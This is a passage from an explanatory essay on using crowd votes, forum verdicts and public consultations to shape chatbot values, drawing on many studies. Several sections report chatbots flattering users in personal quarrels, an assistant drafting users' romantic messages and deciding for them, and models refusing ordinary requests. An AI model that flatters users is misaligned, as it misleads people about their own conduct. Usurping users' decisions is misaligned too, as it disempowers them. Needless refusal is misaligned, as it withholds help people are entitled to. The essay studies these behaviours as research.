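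Size accounted for about half of the variation, though Takemoto had to rely on estimates for commercial models. He also warns that the players were mostly Western and that a shorter distance may not mean better moral judgement in practice. A model that ignored age, as the German guidelines require, but matched the players on everything else would be 0.49 away from them. Sharing the players' preference for executives would bring a model closer to them.

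Larger models don't become more like people on every moral test. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a psychological questionnaire about values such as care, fairness and loyalty, and found that more capable models differed more from a nationally representative human sample. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they asked different questions and compared the models with different people.

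In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the models often refused to answer the crash dilemmas at first because of their safety training. Refusal may be a reasonable response to such a question, but a distance based on choices can't reflect it.

### Forum verdicts on everyday quarrels

Many chatbot users ask whether they have treated a friend or relative badly, while few need to decide whom a car should hit. The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole has a huge supply of human answers to such everyday questions. People describe a conflict, and others reply with a verdict: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is wrong, nobody is wrong, or the story needs more detail.

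*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) is a dataset of 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 verdicts, made for predicting how a community will judge a situation. In one story, the narrator says "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and shuts the door, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

Many other stories divided the voters, so the dataset keeps the full count of verdicts for each one. The researchers also changed how a model represents uncertainty. An ordinary prediction of 50% could mean that half of the voters will blame the author, or that all of them will agree but the model can't predict which way. Their version separates these cases, so a model can predict disagreement with high confidence.

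The models of 2020 did badly on the full stories. On a score where 1 is perfect, the best model scored about 0.3 and people scored 0.49, with an estimated ceiling of 0.71. For a second set, paid workers judged 10,000 short comparisons, such as whether it is worse to put parsley on a roommate's eggs or to tell a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library. The models did much better on these, with the best scoring 0.78 and people scoring 0.80.

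Forum verdicts have weaknesses that a larger dataset would not fix. Voters hear only the author's side, which may help explain why they found the author blameless in 63% of verdicts. The median story had only eight verdicts, too few to measure how divided people are. Voters can also read earlier replies before giving their own.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much other people's verdicts matter in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They asked 2,159 people for verdicts on dilemmas from the same forum, then showed some of them what share of the forum had agreed. Of those who saw this split, without any new arguments, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those shown nothing about other people's views. Seeing the split also made some people more confident, so it could reinforce a mistaken verdict as well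 as correct one.

### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, a system trained on data like this, on a public website. Visitors typed in an action and received a short moral verdict, such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the system. Its training set held about 1.7 million judgements and drew on several earlier collections, including Scruples. Many of the situations came from forums, but paid crowdworkers made most of the judgements.

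Visitors quickly found that they could change a verdict by rewording the question. Delphi sometimes rated a terrible act acceptable if the visitor added that it would make everybody happy. Some of its comparisons between people were racist or sexist. Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a deeper criticism in a 2021 response, arguing that a system trained on average opinions had no authority to tell anyone what was right.

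Delphi's creators answered that they were describing people's judgements, not prescribing them. They added warnings that the site was a research prototype, reflected the views of American crowdworkers and should not be used for advice. They also retrained Delphi to reduce the prejudiced answers. They argued that AI systems will face moral situations anyway, so teaching them nothing about human norms would be risky.

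That last argument is a good reason to do the research. But it is hard to keep describing separate from prescribing on a public website, because someone who asks whether an action is wrong and reads "it's wrong" has received a moral judgement, even if the site carries a disclaimer. "Most of the people we asked thought it was wrong" would have been more accurate. Lourie and colleagues had already warned that one community's norms may not suit another.

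### How citizen science gets reliable answers

Volunteers can produce very reliable data when they are asked questions that have right answers. Galaxy Zoo, which opened in 2007, asked the public to sort photographs of nearly a million galaxies by shape. More than 100,000 people gave over 40 million classifications, about 40 for each galaxy.

This repetition removes most random mistakes. If each volunteer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time and a majority of eleven almost 99%.

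Having many volunteers classify the same image doesn't remove mistakes they share. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers reported more spiral galaxies turning anticlockwise than clockwise, so the astronomers showed them mirror images of some galaxies. A real imbalance would have reversed in the mirror images, but the volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals, so the cause was human perception.

Projects can also use test items, called golden questions, to measure each volunteer's accuracy. Space Warps, a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones, added simulated examples to its real photographs. It then gave more weight to volunteers who were good at spotting the simulated ones.

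In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without known answers, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai each sort the same 20 galaxies into spirals and ellipticals. They all agree on five. Ben is alone in disagreeing on seven, Cai on another seven, and Ana on one. The method goes as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each galaxy as a first guess. By this standard, Ana is right on 19 of 20, or 95%, while Ben and Cai are each right on 13, or 65%.
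2. Use these accuracies to reconsider the answers. On the galaxy where Ana disagreed with the others, her answer has odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, in its favour. Ben and Cai's shared answer has odds of (0.65/0.35)², or about 3.4 to 1. Ana is therefore about 5.5 times as likely to be right, a probability of 85%, even though she was outvoted.
3. Estimate everyone's accuracy again from the revised answers. Ana stays at about 95%, while Ben and Cai fall to about 60%.
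4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The full method also estimates each kind of mistake separately, since someone may recognise every elliptical but miss faint spirals. The results would be rough with three people and 20 galaxies, but a large project has far more data.

### When the disagreement is about values

The same calculation can give very bad results on moral questions. Suppose 100 people judge 20 disputes like one in which a cat owner gives away a new dog because the cat has stopped eating. Seventy always put the older pet first, and the other thirty always put the promise to the dog first. Dawid and Skene's method would rate the seventy as always right and the thirty as always wrong. It would then count a vote from one of the thirty as evidence for the opposite verdict, as it would a vote from a troll who reliably lies.

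Milder versions of the method carry the same risk. Lourie and colleagues screened their paid workers with software that scores people's reliability by how much they agree with one another. Like an arena's filters for unusual votes, it may penalize careful people as well as careless ones.

How serious this is depends partly on whether moral questions have right answers. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for voting rules that come as close as possible to an approximate ethical truth. If there is such a truth, some minorities may be mistaken, as Ben and Cai were about the galaxy. But there is no agreed set of moral test items to check them against, and the majority has been wrong about moral questions before. A safer approach is to keep the groups separate. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with several models instead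 of one, which would at least show a developer where people disagree.

Many labelling tasks fall between classifying galaxies and judging moral dilemmas. Wikipedia uses AI to flag edits that may be harmful, and to test such a tool, someone has to decide which edits are actually harmful. An edit that replaces an article with insults is easy to label, but a clumsy, unsourced paragraph from a well-meaning newcomer is harder.

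Wikibench, which Tzu-Sheng Kuo, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues presented in 2024, lets Wikipedia's volunteer editors build a test set. Editors label whether an edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith. Each edit has a page that shows everyone's labels beside a shared main label, which editors can discuss and change. The dataset keeps the individual labels, so a developer can see whether the main label had wide support.

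Discussion can settle disagreements that collecting more votes would only measure. If one editor calls a deletion vandalism and another points out that the deleted text broke the rules on writing about living people, the first may well change the label. An algorithm given only the two labels could not tell that one editor had missed something. Editors who still disagree after talking are more likely to differ about the standard, such as how much patience a newcomer deserves.

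This takes much more time per label than a click, so it suits a few hundred difficult test cases better than millions of training examples. Showing people each other's labels also risks the kind of influence that Chen and colleagues measured. A site could reduce it by asking editors for their own label before showing them the others. Wikipedia's editors also have an advantage over strangers on a moral forum in their written policies, which they have argued over for years and can cite against each other.

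## How quick votes compare with considered judgement

Votes on chatbot answers can differ from considered judgement, much as Moral Machine players' choices differed from the rules they endorsed. Most of the evidence is about flattery and refusals.

### Flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when people discuss a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot. They ran three experiments with 2,405 paid participants in the United States.

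In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unacceptable. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they paid $4 for this 20-minute session and screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits because they had no similar quarrel to discuss.

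The table shows how the flattering advice changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

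People also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and about 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, so they probably didn't realise they needed to discount the praise.

The results suggest that people reward advice they might later regret taking, but they don't prove it. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot's harshness. In the real quarrels, nobody had established who was right, and some participants may have had good reason to feel surer of themselves. Each person also saw only one kind of advice, whereas an Arena voter compares two answers.

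In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who picked the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A vote for the flattering chatbot may therefore accurately reflect how the conversation felt, but it is misleading when a developer treats it as a judgement of the advice.

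Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, those who talked to the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person in a quarrel any more than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues' result may come partly from comparing a flattering chatbot with a harsh one, though the two teams measured different attitudes.

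### What real users gave a thumbs-up

Both studies recruited people for an experiment, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used an AI system to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might give people false beliefs, or make value judgements and personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

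The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In some conversations of the kind they were looking for, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them when to send them. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

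That regret is closer to considered judgement than a thumbs-up is, because it came after the user had seen the consequences. But only some users expressed it, and others may have been glad to hand over a difficult decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI.

They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer that carried more of these risks, so developers can't assume that a reward model will correct the bias in the ratings.

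### When more flattery doesn't win

Users don't always reward extra flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a version told to be more sycophantic.

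The ordinary chatbot was already biased towards the participant's first idea, and gave 63% more arguments for it than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations across all the decisions. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a prediction, 82% had expected them to move further apart. For example, if those leaning towards generosity would have given a stranger $6 on average without the chatbot and the rest $3, moving apart could mean averages of $7 and $2.

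The likely reason is that even biased advice contained useful information. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were more accurate than those who decided alone. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the movement towards the middle, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

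This is good evidence that ratings can track usefulness. It is consistent with the finding that people prefer a flattering chatbot to a critical one, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with more flattery. They suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people want. Their tasks were also mostly about money, numbers and public policy, while a person who has quarrelled with a friend may want comfort more than information.

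Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This bears on older figures, such as Cheng and colleagues' finding that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They tested those models in 2025, so the exact number is weak evidence about the chatbots of December 2026.

### Why refusals lose votes

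Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from an early release of Arena data. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a model to recognise refusals, and used it to sort the rest.

| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 16% | 46% | 39% |
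| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals scored 28.5% and normal answers 51.5%. At that rate, a model that refused 5% more questions than its rivals would lose about 8 Arena points, roughly the gap between first and second place in November 2026. A ranking based on votes can therefore give a company a reason to make its model refuse less.

Answers with an ethical warning did as well as normal ones, so voters did not object to caution itself. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on ways of refusing, also found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial help. Pasch found that voters were more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly harmful and when the refusal was longer and more specific.

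The refusals probably deserved to lose many of those votes. Early chatbots also refused requests for dark humour or for help with cheating in a video game, and a user might still vote against such a refusal after thinking carefully. But if the user wants to break into a neighbour's email, their vote is poor evidence however long they think about it, because the neighbour is affected and has no vote.

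Newer research gives a more mixed picture. The same model may refuse a question one day and answer a nearly identical one the next. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) matched such cases in two public collections of conversations and checked whether the user sent another message. This is close to an experiment because chance largely decides which users get a refusal.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough results, refusals made users less likely to continue. The drop ranged from 3 to 17 percentage points and was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. If half of that model's users would otherwise have continued, about a third would do so after a refusal. The other six combinations showed no clear effect, and the estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was almost zero.

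The size of the loss therefore depends on the model and its users, and even the newer models in Kireyev's data are now old. Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous signal. In one dataset, users whose requests were refused seemed to continue more often, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people repeating the request.

People may also rate a model lower for admitting that it doesn't know something. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people correct and false answers generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most participants also saw refusals from these models. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

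OpenAssistant's volunteers had the opposite guideline, to rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer. However, the participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a false answer. The cat owner might prefer "I don't know" to a wrong dose of medicine. Explaining the refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also didn't put more trust in a chatbot's other answers when it sometimes refused.

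### Errors that voters can and cannot see

Voters can reject an error only if they notice it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI system to check whether the cited pages supported the claims they were cited for.

Answers with more citations won more often, whether the citations were supporting (a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley–Terry model) or irrelevant (0.273). One extra unit of either kind would raise an answer's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 57%. Voters seem to have rewarded links without checking where they led. These are correlations, so answers with more links may also have been better in other ways.

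By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that its voters, researchers who compare answers based on scientific papers, clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the text. Answer length influenced them less than half as much as it influenced Search Arena's voters (coefficients of 0.141 and 0.334). Researchers know what a good citation looks like and may recognise the cited papers.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. They also preferred fewer but more varied citations. Voters can see a mismatch without opening any links, which they would have to do to find out whether a source is relevant.

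Votes can be good evidence about errors that people can spot in the time they spend. Search Arena's voters agreed with experts 68% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 50% by chance. In the earlier Arena study, careful checkers mostly picked the same winners as the voters. As chatbots improve, though, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will probably take expertise or a second source to find.

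### Asking the public for rules

Instead of asking which answer people prefer, a developer can ask what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process, which had five steps:

1. A survey company recruited a paid panel of about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in characteristics such as age and income.
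2. Participants used Polis, an online consultation tool, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements of their own. They produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
3. Polis grouped people who had voted alike. It found two groups, which agreed on most statements.
4. The organisers selected statements with broad support, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles for a "public constitution".
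5. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another, by the same method, on a constitution written by its own staff.

Like Community Notes, Polis has a score that favours agreement between groups. It multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement, with a small correction for groups that cast few votes. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, 78.5% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher, though fewer people support it overall.

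The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score weakens that objection for a minority large and united enough to form its own group, but it doesn't help a minority whose members are scattered across both groups.

The public constitution may have served one such minority, people with disabilities, better than ordinary votes would have. It included a principle about being accessible to them, which Anthropic's own constitution lacked. In the invented screen-reader example, many people who vote for decorated answers might well support a rule that answers should be accessible to everyone. They wouldn't be contradicting themselves, because nobody had told them when they voted how the decorations affected other people.

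The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. When asked about contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe them positively than to refuse. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but it later added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

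The tests show that public input doesn't have to make a model worse, but the participants never voted on the model's answers, so we can't tell from the tests whether the public would approve of them. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a trained model follows each principle.

The process also falls short of considered judgement. Participants cast about 35 votes each. They could read other people's statements but not argue with them, because Polis has no reply button. Someone may also sincerely support a rule about balanced advice and still vote for the chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel.

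### Looking for the values behind an opinion

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to learn more about people's reasons. OpenAI funded the project, which collected 500 Americans' views through a paid panel. Participants considered three deliberately divisive questions someone might ask ChatGPT, including a request for advice about abortion.

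Each participant first told a chatbot how ChatGPT should respond. The chatbot asked follow-up questions and summarised what the person cared about on a "values card". Participants then compared other people's cards. They read about someone who had moved from one value to another in the same situation, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

The results form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph. Each link connects two values in a particular context and points to the one people consider wiser. In the cat owner's case, one card might be about restoring peace quickly and another about learning what each animal fears. If many people judge that moving from the first to the second makes an owner wiser, the second ranks higher in the graph for questions about nervous pets. It might not appear in the graph for unrelated questions, such as which sofa to choose.

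About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't put their own value at the top. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it themselves often rose to the top, although these women had no extra votes.

This result is promising because it suggests that people can recognise relevant experience when they see the reasoning behind it. But feeling represented doesn't show that a person would hold the same view next month. The chatbot also wrote the cards, so its wording could have made some values sound wiser than others. The study produced a graph, not a trained model, so it couldn't test whether a chatbot would apply these values well.

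Klingefjord and colleagues think the effort is worthwhile because powerful AI systems that simply do what their operators intend could wage wars or create addictive products.

### What developers did with public opinion

OpenAI has asked people about its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In early 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed examples of model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) presented a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they disagreed.

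This is more direct influence than most volunteers have, but OpenAI set the agenda. Asking people to react to an existing document makes it easy to find wording they dislike but harder to learn what they would have written themselves. The company also decided which disagreements should lead to changes.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves. In October 2026, however, the company reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. A change from 2025 could survive in substance under one of these values after its original wording has gone, so the people surveyed can't easily see how much influence they still have. OpenAI could help by publishing a list that shows where each change they prompted appears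 in the new version.

Anthropic's largest recent exercise was more open-ended. In 2026 it published the results of interviews with about 81,000 Claude users, in which an AI interviewer asked about their hopes and fears for AI. Participants volunteered and could raise subjects that no survey had listed. An interview gives people more room to explain their views than a thumbs-up does, but these users didn't hear opposing views or weigh one another's arguments. People who avoid Claude, perhaps because of the fears Anthropic wanted to hear about, could not take part.

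The four projects also put different questions to different people, so their results can't show which method gets closest to considered judgement. To find out, a developer would have to ask one group of people for a quick vote, give half of them information and time to discuss it, and then ask everyone again.

### Whether preferences are the right yardstick

One argument for relying on preferences is that people know their own circumstances best. The cat owner knows how much noise the neighbours will tolerate and how many weeks of closed doors the household can bear. A developer who overrules the owner's vote needs other evidence of what the owner wants, and may just be substituting their own taste. People also have a right to make choices that experts consider unwise.

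Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton make the opposing case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, partly because people work out many preferences on the spot from several values that may conflict. People sometimes have no settled way to weigh one value against another, and the cat owner may have none for weighing a promise to the dog against the cat's health. A forced choice records a preference anyway, and a reward model is then trained on it as if it were a fact about the owner. When people favour different models, as PRISM's paid participants did, averaging their ratings doesn't explain why they disagree or which compromise they would accept.

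Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate. We expect vets to tell the truth about the animal and to mention serious risks, and don't judge them only by how much their clients enjoy the appointment. Under similar standards, an AI that gives advice about pets would have to admit when it didn't know an answer, even if a confident guess would win more votes.

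But someone still has to settle the standards, and any public process for doing so will involve people approving some proposals over others. Polis participants voted on statements, and the moral graph depends on judgements about which value is wiser. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people should express preferences on. Voting on a rule or a value requires them to think beyond a single chatbot answer, but the rule or value can be so general that nearly everyone agrees with it and nobody learns what the chatbot should do in a hard case.

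Sharma and colleagues give a reason to be careful about replacing votes with a better account of people's values. They regard values as something each person has to discover, and argue that an AI which substitutes its own judgement for people's can disempower them even when the intention is good. On that view, an AI should respond to a bad vote by giving the voter better information, perhaps by mentioning what a friend they have quarrelled with might be feeling, and then respect their decision.

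The organisers' choice of participants, opening statements and background material can also slant the outcome of a public process. The four leaders of Huang and colleagues' project turned the Polis votes into a constitution. They had to decide which statements meant the same thing and how to phrase the result, and a small change in wording can matter a great deal once a model is trained on it.

None of this is evidence that the organisers steered the result on purpose. Anthropic published the public constitution beside its own, so outsiders can compare the two. A stronger check would be to have a second team with different political views write its own version from the same statements and votes. If the two teams' versions differed widely, the organisers' choices would explain more of the result than the public's votes.
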